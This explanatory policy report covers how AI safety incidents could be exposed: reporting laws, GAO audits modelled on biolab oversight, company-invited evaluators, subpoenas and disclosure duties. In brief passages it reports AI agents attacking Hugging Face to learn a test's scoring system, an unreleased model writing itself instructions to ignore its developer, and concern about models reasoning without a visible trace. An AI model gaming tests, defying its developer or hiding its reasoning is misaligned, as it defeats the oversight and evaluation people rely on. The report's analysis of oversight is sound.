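The leaked Anthropic draft that Wiblin described would also have displaced state reporting rules. Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part, so the leaked wording is a poor guide to what the company will finally support.

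The best argument for preemption is that companies should not have to follow several versions of the same rule. From January 2027, a developer will have 72 hours to report a serious accident to New York and 15 days to report it to California. The extra work seems modest, because the definitions are identical and a developer could send much the same facts to both states.

SB 53 offers another way to spare companies duplicate reports. The Office of Emergency Services may approve a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer can then satisfy the state's rule by following the federal one. Breaking the federal rule would still violate California law, and the state could still act later. SB 53 does, however, override city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

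The FRONTIER Act's trigger is better than SB 53's, so a state that gave up its own reporting rule in exchange might learn about more accidents, if its attorney general chose to receive the reports. But the state would also lose the power to respond to the next accident, which matters more. The bill would let the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies it covers. If cheaper training methods let a smaller developer build a dangerous model below the threshold, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

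Congress has been slow so far. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte said in September that he hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November, and that the 11 bills could be combined for a House vote in December. None of the bills had reached the House floor by then.

On 18 November, California published recommendations for new AI safety legislation, including ongoing oversight requirements for developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its current Section 9, California could not use the recommended legislation to widen SB 53's definition of a reportable incident.

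## Outside audits and compulsory investigations

A report that a company files with the government is the company's own account of its accident, and someone else has to read the company's records to check it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies and programmes for Congress, can demand agencies' files and publishes most of what it finds, but it generally has no such power over AI companies. Outsiders instead have to rely on evaluators whom the companies let in, new audit laws, and committees and regulators that can issue subpoenas.

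### How a GAO audit works

Journalists and watchdogs cannot commission a GAO audit. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* requires GAO to evaluate a federal programme when either house of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks. GAO can also start an audit itself. In practice, any member of Congress may request one by writing to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. GAO gives priority to work required by laws and committee reports, then to requests from party and committee leaders, and then to those from individual members. A junior member's request therefore gets higher priority if a committee leader signs it. GAO usually accepts or declines within ten business days.

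If a journalist asks about an audit in progress, GAO will say who requested it and what questions it covers, unless the work is classified or concerns possible crimes.

Agencies must give GAO the records it needs. GAO (2019) explains that these include drafts, internal advice and confidential business papers, which an agency could often withhold from a FOIA requester. GAO does not have to sign a confidentiality agreement first, but its staff must guard the records as strictly as the agency does and face the same penalties for leaking them. If an agency stalls, the Comptroller General can write to its head, who has 20 days to describe the withheld record and explain why the agency is withholding it. The Comptroller General can then report the refusal to the President and Congress and, after another 20 days, sue in the federal district court in Washington.

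The U.S. Code bars GAO from suing for foreign intelligence records or for records that a statute specifically keeps from it. For some internal and law enforcement records, the President or the White House budget director can block a suit by certifying that disclosure would seriously impair the government's work.

When the auditors finish, they send the agency a draft and usually allow 7 to 30 days for comments. GAO publishes those comments with its own response. The member of Congress who requested the audit can delay publication by up to 30 days. GAO keeps classified and sensitive reports off its website but generally lists their titles if the titles are unclassified, so outsiders can learn that the reports exist.

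The agency then has 180 days to tell Congress what it is doing about the recommendations. GAO checks on progress and lists open recommendations in a public database searchable by agency or keyword.

FOIA does not cover GAO, so a requester cannot use it to get an audit's underlying files from that office. GAO refers people who want another body's records back to that body. But audit reports often mention particular documents, which a requester can then ask the agency for by name.

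### What GAO found at biology laboratories

GAO has examined high-containment laboratories, which handle pathogens such as those that cause anthrax and Ebola, since at least 2007. For *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), its auditors surveyed 12 federal agencies, visited laboratories and studied four well-known incidents, including Texas A&M's failure to report its infections. The number of laboratories had grown quickly after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The auditors found that no agency was responsible for tracking them all or judging their combined risk, and that regulators relied partly on laboratories to monitor and report themselves.

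Then, in 2010, the select agent programme revised its definition of an exposure and gave examples of events that laboratories must report. It also set up a hotline for anonymous reports to an inspector general.

The auditors' main proposal was a single body to evaluate all the laboratories. According to GAO, White House national security staff offered no comment on the idea in 2009 and rejected it in 2012. GAO repeated the proposal in 2023, adding that the body should also look at privately funded work on pathogens with pandemic potential. The government had still not acted by December 2025. Such a body might have helped to find laboratories like the one in Reedley, although the owners of an unlicensed laboratory are unlikely to report it voluntarily.

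The next audit, GAO's 2016 *High-Containment Laboratories*, examined accidents with pathogens that were supposed to be dead. Laboratories often kill, or inactivate, a pathogen so that staff can ship it or study it with fewer precautions, but the process sometimes fails and they ship live organisms. The select agent programme had counted 10 such incidents between 2003 and 2015, and the audit identified 11 more. The true total may be higher than 21 because the programme's reporting form did not ask laboratories to identify this kind of accident. The programme added "inactivation failure" to the form in November 2017.

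The auditors also found that the programme had referred several laboratories for further investigation, but not the Department of Health and Human Services, which helps to run the programme and had two such incidents in 2014. A year later GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) examined this conflict of interest more closely. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture both own and inspect laboratories that work with select agents. Their agreement already said that neither should lead inspections of its own laboratories, but GAO wanted firmer checks that they followed it. Since December 2017 they have had a joint procedure under which the CDC leads inspections of the Department of Agriculture's laboratories and the Department leads inspections of the CDC's. Britain had gone further by giving inspections to an independent health and safety agency.

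GAO judged the programme against its own criteria for effective oversight. *Containment Strategies* (ASIS International, 2018), a security trade magazine's account of the audit, reports that these include independence, the ability to carry out reviews, technical expertise, openness to those most affected and enough authority to make laboratories comply. GAO has since marked all 11 recommendations from the audit as implemented.

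GAO's audits of research that makes pathogens more dangerous have achieved less so far. Under a 2017 policy, proposals that are "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens need a special review by the Department of Health and Human Services. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated", so funding agencies could interpret it differently and might fail to refer a risky project. The auditors had read the policy and the paperwork for selected grants, and interviewed officials and outside experts. They asked the department to define the phrase and tell the public more about who conducts the reviews and how. The department had done neither by December 2025.

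The latest audit, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), compared what four health agencies told the public about their risk reviews with what they told other officials. In December 2024 the agencies sent the White House a report on the risks of certain projects and the precautions taken, but they did not give the public that information. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said they did not publish such details because no rule required it. Officials at the CDC and another agency supported publishing general information. The Department of Health and Human Services neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation to share more, but promised to be open once the White House finishes a new policy on this research.

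The audit is useful to requesters even if the department does nothing. It discloses NIH officials' estimate that the agency supported 200 to 300 projects a year involving certain dangerous agents. It also gives the date, recipient and subject of the report to the White House, which is enough to request it under FOIA.

Over the past decade GAO has made 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research, and by December 2025 it counted all but nine as implemented. That is a good rate, but a change to a form counts as much in that total as a new regulator. The government has been more willing to change its procedures than to set up a national body or publish more about risky research. "Implemented" also means only that the agency did what GAO asked, which may or may not have made accidents rarer.

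GAO audits are also slow. The 2009 audit took nearly four years and the 2026 audit took two, so a records request is still faster for someone who needs to know what happened in a laboratory last month.

### What GAO could examine in AI

GAO can audit federal programmes that deal with AI companies. A congressional committee could ask GAO how the Commerce Department's testing centre handles information from developers, or why the government's cyber office withheld every record Protect Democracy requested. The auditors could read a company's confidential papers in the agency's files, which the agency could withhold from a journalist under Exemption 4. They could not publish the company's secrets, but they could report whether officials had received a warning and what they had done with it. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, GAO could also audit how the federal office that received incident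 reports had handled them.

GAO mostly cannot audit California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, because it does not audit purely state programmes that have no connection to federal matters. It does sometimes study how states handle a problem to help Congress write a law, so a committee working on a federal reporting rule could ask it to look at California's experience. California's State Auditor, who takes requests from a committee of state legislators, could also examine how the office handles the reports.

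GAO can subpoena a private person or company, including an AI developer, only for records to which a law or an agreement already gives it access. It has some rights to information from federal contractors, and several frontier developers have federal contracts. GAO might therefore be able to get records of how a company spent defence department money, but it probably couldn't get the logs of a commercial training run.

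Congress could change this by giving GAO a right of access to developers' safety records, and GAO's existing subpoena power would then apply to those records. None of the main federal proposals would do this. They would leave private auditors to audit the companies.

### Audits in law and in promises

| Measure | What it provides for | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent audit every year | Law, with audits from 2028 |
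| Great American AI Act | Two third-party audits a year for developers with revenue above $500 million | Draft released in June, later split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits | Pending in the House |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Private draft |
| White House accord | An external auditor for each company that signed | Signed in September, voluntary |

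Illinois has gone furthest, because it will legally require developers to be audited every year. They will not be able to put off an audit until they have had an accident or have a flattering result to show.

Anyone can claim to be an expert on AI safety. California's registry of auditors lets companies, officials and journalists see who is offering to do audits, but a registry cannot make a company hire anyone on it.

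The audits in the Great American AI Act, the June draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The same sponsors' FRONTIER Act would also require independent auditing and ongoing safety assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

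As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new audit duties, but Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

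Anthropic's draft bill would require an evaluator who found certain kinds of imminent risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators under contract to a company normally report to the company, but under the draft, officials would hear of a danger even if the company preferred to deal with it quietly. An evaluator who found evidence of a past accident, with no danger remaining, might not have to tell anyone. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation.

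The White House accord is the weakest of these measures. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to the Associated Press, Trump called it an agreement to "self-police". Dropping the auditor would not in itself break any law, although the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception.

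### Evaluators whom companies invite in

Some developers invited outside evaluators while lawmakers were still drafting legislation. They have most often invited two small nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. METR is funded mainly by donations and has said it does not take payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though it has accepted free access and computing credits.

The best-known inquiry followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate, but its staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Hindustan Times reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI later fired, warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

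METR's report concluded that the agents' attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring system worked, whereas OpenAI's first accounts had described a search for the answers. The difference matters for designing safer tests, because locking away the answers would not have removed that motive. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic days later with a public warning, described the report as a shock.

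An outsider with no access could not have produced these findings. But OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, and readers cannot tell what METR would have found beyond them. Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR hired to help read the logs, was not a neutral choice because he had publicly called for an investigation. However, a critic of the company is less likely than a friend to soften his findings.

Anthropic's arrangement is broader and is not tied to one accident. METR's "employee-like access" there covers hardware, office space and internal tools, but not the architectures (basic designs) of Anthropic's models.

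That exception matters because the researchers OpenAI fired were worried about new architectures that would let a model reason at length without writing its reasoning down. METR could probably observe that a model wrote down less of its reasoning than its predecessor, but without seeing the design it might be unable to say why, or whether the next model would be worse. Anthropic is reasonable to fear leaks, but it could perhaps let one or two vetted evaluators see the design under strict conditions, as governments do with classified work.

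OpenAI also ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. Public bodies also redact documents, and agencies check GAO's drafts for classified or sensitive material before publication. But a FOIA requester can ask a judge to review the deletions, and GAO can publish its disagreement with an agency. In the pilot, OpenAI decided what to remove, and METR's statement is the only evidence readers have that anything is missing.

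### Who pays and who decides

| | GAO audit of an agency | Auditor hired by a developer | METR at OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | The developer, unless a law sets up a fund | Mainly METR's donors |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Congress or GAO | The developer, perhaps from a register | The developer decides whom to admit |
| What may the auditor see? | Most agency records, including confidential business papers | What the contract or the law allows | Internal systems at Anthropic, but not model architectures; a limited inquiry at OpenAI |
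| What may the auditor publish? | A full report, less classified and sensitive material | What the contract or the law allows | Its own report on Hugging Face; findings from the pilot with redactions |

The middle column depends heavily on the details of the law. A statute that requires only an "independent" audit would let a developer choose a lenient firm, show it a few policies and keep the result private. If the statute required the auditor to file the full report with a state office, a public-records law might cover the report, unless the legislature exempted it, as California did with incident reports.

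Developers are likely to object first that two audits a year would take up the time of the engineers who know the systems best, and that this would be hardest on small firms. The federal proposals partly answer this by leaving small firms out. The Great American AI Act's audits started at $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic's framework covers only companies that earn that much from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Auditors can also concentrate on the riskiest work. After the 2017 audit, the select agent programme began to schedule inspections by risk, scoring each laboratory on its size, the agents it holds and its past violations. An AI auditor could likewise spend more time on a new model with hacking skills than on a small update to an old one.

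The objection that there are too few auditors is harder to answer. METR and Redwood alone have carried out the Hugging Face inquiry and OpenAI's pilot, and METR is now at Anthropic too. Biology had the same problem, even though its subject is older and better understood. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. needs to improve oversight of labs handling dangerous pathogens* describes overworked inspectors who finished their reports late, and a physical security expert whom the Department of Agriculture's inspection service asked to inspect ventilation systems. A poor audit can be worse than none, because it reassures people who would otherwise keep asking questions.

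Training can fix this, but slowly. The select agent programme had a joint course for new inspectors by September 2020, three years after GAO criticised its training. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, so the state, or the firms hoping to do them, would have to start training auditors now. Until there are enough, lawmakers could require less frequent but deeper audits.

The third objection is capture, the gradual loss of an auditor's independence from the company it audits. An auditor paid by a developer has a reason to keep it happy. One warning comes from Facebook, which had to hire an outside assessor to check its privacy programme every two years under a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The accounting firm PwC found Facebook's controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although the company had learned in 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy,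 had improperly obtained its users' data.

METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure on an evaluator, but a company can still stop inviting an evaluator who embarrasses it. So far this does not seem to have happened to METR, which criticised OpenAI in August and was inside the company for the pilot by October. That is weak evidence, though, because it covers one evaluator over two months. A state could assign auditors to developers and fund the auditors from a levy on the industry, so that no company picked its own. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture solved a similar problem more cheaply by inspecting each other's laboratories, but rival AI companies could hardly do that without revealing their secrets to each other.

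### Subpoenas and the Federal Trade Commission

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses from a private company if Congress could legislate on the subject, and a trade secret is not a valid reason to refuse. The committee can then publish what it receives. On 19 November 2026 Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released export licensing records that showed the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. Federal law generally keeps such records confidential, so a FOIA requester would have had little chance of getting them.

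Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, after winning at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that the oversight agenda of Democrats and their allies includes AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that Democrats would have to plant "new forests" for all the subpoenas.

It isn't clear who will issue the subpoenas. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction. Several committees might request overlapping records without any of them investigating an accident to the end. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new bipartisan group of House members, plans to assess the causes of AI failures and brief Congress. Caucuses have no subpoena power, so it will depend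 on what its contacts in companies and government choose to tell it.

A company that receives a congressional subpoena usually negotiates how much to hand over. If it refuses, the committee can ask its chamber to hold the company in contempt. The Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute, and it will answer to a Republican president until January 2029. The Senate can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against a private company. Either route can take months, and a document demand lapses unless the next Congress renews it.

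Committees also have their own interests, and the majority may choose to release documents that embarrass an opponent or make a good hearing. A subpoena works best when someone already knows what to ask for. A committee that knew the dates of the Hugging Face attack could demand OpenAI's internal messages for those weeks, much as the Sunshine Project asked Texas A&M for e-mails about its infections, and OpenAI would have to answer even though it is a private company. Staff who know about an accident can help a committee decide what to request.

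The Federal Trade Commission can also order companies to answer written questions, hand over documents and send staff to testify, and it can go to court if they refuse. An official there confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the commission had opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Unlike a congressional committee, the commission can sue companies for deceiving customers. The settlements that often follow can require years of outside assessments, like those at Facebook.

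Its consumer protection powers may not cover some accidents, such as an escape from a test environment that harmed no customer and contradicted no public claim.

The main drawback for the public is secrecy. Documents that the commission obtains in an investigation are exempt from FOIA, and an inquiry that ends without a case may leave outsiders nothing to read. The commission does sometimes publish its findings. In January 2024 it ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to explain their partnerships and investments, and its staff published a report a year later. The law also lets the commission give confidential material to a congressional committee that asks for it, after notifying the company. If a company formally challenges one of the commission's demands, its petition and the commission's ruling normally become public, so journalists can look there first.

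## Requiring companies to publish records themselves

Committees and regulators that obtain a company's records may never publish them. If companies had to publish the records themselves, anyone could read them online, just as anyone can now read the minutes that universities post from their biosafety committees. California already requires AI companies to publish descriptions of how they plan to manage catastrophic risks and what data they used to train their models, but it does not require them to publish an account of what went wrong in their laboratories.

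### Conditions attached to public money

Universities have many disclosure duties because they take federal grants. The Shelby Amendment of 1998 is the best-known attempt to open their research files through grant conditions, and partly overrode *Forsham v. Harris*.

The amendment grew out of a dispute over air pollution. Federally funded Harvard researchers had found higher death rates in cities with more fine soot in the air, and the Environmental Protection Agency relied on their work when it tightened its standards in 1997. Harvard refused to release the raw data, which included health details that people had given in confidence. Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama then added the amendment to a spending act. The amendment required the White House budget office to open all data from federal research grants to FOIA requests. Scientists objected that industries would use requests to harass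 researchers and expose patients, and the budget office narrowed the requirement considerably in its 1999 rule.

Under that rule, a requester writes to the agency that paid for the research, and the agency must get the data from the grant recipient. The rule covers data only if researchers produced it under a federal award and published their findings, and the government used those findings to develop a regulation or another action with the force of law. It excludes trade secrets, drafts, peer reviews and messages between colleagues. It would not have helped the Sunshine Project, which needed e-mails about infections.

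The Shelby Amendment shows that a government can attach a right of access to the work it funds without opening the recipient's other files. Frontier AI developers take few grants, so the obvious substitute is a contract. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Defence contracts commonly give suppliers 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect certain protected information. A similar clause could require an AI company to publish an account of any accident involving the model it sells to the government. Agencies often buy much the same models as other customers, so the public could also learn about accidents involving a commercial product.

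A company that disliked the clause could turn down the contract, since $200 million is a small sum to companies that earn billions. An agency that badly wanted the model might drop the clause. The officials who write the contracts may not want publication either, as Protect Democracy's lawsuit suggests.

The Constitution also limits such conditions. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition controlled what they said outside the funded programme. A duty to publish facts about the model an agency buys would be easier to defend than one covering every training run at the company.

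Offering access to government computing power is a weaker way to get companies to publish records. SB 53 calls for a plan, due by 1 January 2027 if the state funds the work, for a public research computing cluster called CalCompute. California could require the cluster's users to publish records of their accidents. But frontier developers rent or build far more computing power than a state is likely to offer, so the requirement would mainly affect universities and start-ups.

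Attaching conditions to tax breaks would reach more of the industry, since many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. A legislature could limit the exemption to companies that publish incident reports. But the company claiming the exemption may be a landlord or cloud provider rather than the developer whose model was involved in the incident. Developers could also put their next data centre in a state with no such condition.

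### Minutes of a safety committee

Lawmakers could also use biosafety committee minutes as a model for AI companies. The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to set up a board committee on safety, and a law or contract could require each company to post the minutes of that committee's meetings.

Texas A&M's minutes show that such documents can reveal accidents nobody had asked about, but also that a committee can leave out a lot if the rules don't specify what to include. Useful minutes from an AI company would need at least the following.

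| What the minutes should record | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| The name and version of each model, and a lasting reference number for each test or training run | To follow one project through several meetings and find out whether a model is still in use |
| The safeguards, such as limits on internet access and live monitoring | To compare the plan with what happened |
| The decision, the votes, any conditions, and decisions taken outside the meeting | To see whether anyone objected and whether the committee saw the riskiest work |
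| For each accident, the dates when it happened, when staff noticed it and when the company told those affected | To measure delay |
| What the model did, the barrier it crossed, the suspected cause and the repair, with a deadline | To check later whether the company made the repair |
| The reason for each redaction | To challenge it |

Minutes published promptly could have revealed the Australian Medicare intrusion weeks before OpenAI's e-mail did, without describing the flaw in the portal. However, a company should tell a victim before it tells the public.

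The NIH Guidelines also require at least two members of a biosafety committee to represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. An AI company's committee would benefit from the same rule, because outside members can object when the minutes omit something.

The main objection to publishing minutes is that staff may speak less openly in meetings, and managers may settle difficult questions by telephone and bring only the result to the committee. Requiring facts and dates but not a transcript would reduce this problem. A company could still keep an accident off the agenda, so auditors or employees would have to check the minutes against the company's logs.

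### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased models' weights, and how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

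A large developer must also comply with its framework, so it breaks the law if it breaks its own published rules. After an accident, journalists can compare the company's conduct with the framework. If a framework promises continuous monitoring of risky tests, for example, and a later report reveals that nobody was monitoring one, a journalist can ask the Attorney General to investigate.

A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. Smaller developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large ones must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may put all this in the system card they would probably have published anyway.

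A company has to publish these reports only when it makes a model available to others, which leaves a large gap for anyone investigating a laboratory accident. If it uses a model only internally, it sends summaries of its risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public can't request them. SB 53 would therefore not have made OpenAI publish a report on the unreleased Astra model that wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer.

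Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. The description resembles a Vaughn index, but SB 53 does not let outsiders ask a judge to review the redactions. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

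Since January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, whether the developer bought them, when it collected them, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

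The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and has no minimum company size. It has no penalties of its own, so the Attorney General would have to use the state's general law against unfair competition to enforce it. It exempts some systems, such as those built for national defence and supplied only to federal bodies.

So far, companies have given little detail under this duty. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's summary as grouping data across its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers. An illustrator checking whether a company trained on her drawings may find a source and a range of dates, but no list of works.

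A summary may also miss the worst problems. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) point out in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used set of training images because they could examine the dataset itself. They use this to argue for AB 2013, but the law requires only a description of the data, which could not mention such material if the developer had never noticed it.

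### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at several American universities have produced since 2023, is the most systematic measure of what AI companies publish. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on a 100-point scale.

The researchers wrote a set of indicators, each with a definition, an example and notes on what would satisfy it. The indicators cover the resources used to build a company's main model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. The team asked companies to submit reports on their own practices, and seven did. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected public information themselves, using AI agents to help with the search and checking everything the agents found. They then scored each company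 and talked with it about its practices.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Lowest | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM and the rest of the top group sell mainly to other businesses. Most of the companies whose models raise fears of catastrophic accidents scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

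The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. This was partly because the researchers changed the index's indicators and added four companies that all scored in the bottom half. But companies also withheld information that they or their rivals used to publish. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' summary, adds that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google published its Gemini 2.5 report late, despite having publicly committed to publishing such documents.

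SB 53 now makes part of that commitment a legal duty by requiring companies to publish a report by the time they release the model. The index came out in December 2025, a few weeks before the law's duties began, so it can't show whether the law has helped.

The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects on society. They disclosed more about tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often too little for anyone else to repeat the tests. The index awards points for disclosure without judging whether a company is safe or its disclosures are true, so an accident investigator can use it to learn what a company usually publishes, but not how well it runs its laboratory. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead researchers, joined Google in October 2025. The team says it had finished the scores by then and that a colleague reviewed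 his contributions.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued California's Attorney General over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked a federal court to stop the state enforcing the law while the case went on.

xAI's most far-reaching claim is that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The outcome depends heavily on how strictly the courts review the law.

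| Level of review | What the law must satisfy | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling public interest and a rule tightly fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest, which the rule directly advances without going further than necessary | The trial judge |
| Lenient review of factual product information | Facts that are not controversial, and a duty that is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | The law's supporters, including groups that filed briefs for California |

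xAI argues that customers care about how well a model performs, not about the data behind it, and that only rivals would use the summaries. Developers compete by finding data that others lack, so it regards the identity of its sources as a trade secret. California replies that the summaries are ordinary facts about a product, which help people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and groups, compares AB 2013 to a rule requiring a list of ingredients on food.

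In its challenge to AB 2013, California's law requiring AI developers to post summaries of their training data, xAI cites several precedents. One is a 2002 ruling in which a federal appeals court stopped Massachusetts from making tobacco companies hand over the ingredients of each brand for possible publication. The court treated the recipes as property that the state could not take without paying. AB 2013 requires much less detail than a recipe, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries without going to court. xAI has posted one too, which makes it harder to believe that a summary at that level reveals its secrets. But the law doesn't define how much detail is enough, so xAI could reasonably worry that the state will later demand more. xAI also argues that this lack of definition makes the law unconstitutionally vague.

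The property claim is strongest for older models. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a company could not object to the disclosure of trade secrets it had given a regulator knowing that the law allowed disclosure. AB 2013 covers systems released before the law existed, so their developers had no such warning. A condition in a new government contract would avoid this problem, because the company would know the terms before it signed.

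On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, and thought they were probably commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he also found xAI's account of its trade secrets too general because the company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. But he wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on its free speech claim once the court had more evidence.

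xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. According to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports. The court had not ruled by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused the case in his own court. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law for now, so it need not settle whether the law is constitutional.

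The climate decision, issued nine days before the hearing, may matter more for SB 53 than for AB 2013. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court blocked requirements to report emissions throughout their supply chains and to publish reports on the financial risks that climate change poses to them.

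A company's summary of its own training data looks more like the emissions figures that survived. The risk assessments that SB 53 makes developers publish look more like the climate-risk reports, because they involve judgement about what might happen, although they concern the company's own product. A developer could use that similarity to challenge SB 53. A duty to publish the date of an accident, the model involved and what it did would be easier to defend, because those are facts about the company's own operations.

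Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on free speech could also threaten New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A narrower ruling on vagueness or trade secrets would do less damage to other laws. The people quoted in the article, who support AB 2013, think xAI will probably lose.

### South Africa's right to request private records

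A duty to publish covers only what lawmakers thought to include. South Africa also lets people ask private companies for other records, under its Promotion of Access to Information Act of 2000. The act implements a constitutional right to information that someone else holds and that a person needs to exercise or protect a right.

People who ask a South African government body for a record do not have to give a reason, but those who ask a private company must name the right at stake and explain why they need the record to protect it. The company generally has 30 days to answer and can extend that by up to 30 more. It may refuse in order to protect matters such as trade secrets, another person's privacy or legal advice. But it must release a record that reveals a serious breach of the law, or an imminent and serious risk to public safety or the environment, if the public interest clearly outweighs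 the harm from disclosure. An unsuccessful requester can complain to the country's Information Regulator and then go to court. Companies covered by these rules must also publish a manual describing the kinds of records they hold, which helps people work out what to ask for.

The act has forced companies to release important records. The Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance, a community group, asked the steelmaker ArcelorMittal for its plan for dealing with pollution at one of its plants. The company refused, and the group had to wait about three years until, in 2014, the Supreme Court of Appeal ordered the company to hand the plan over.

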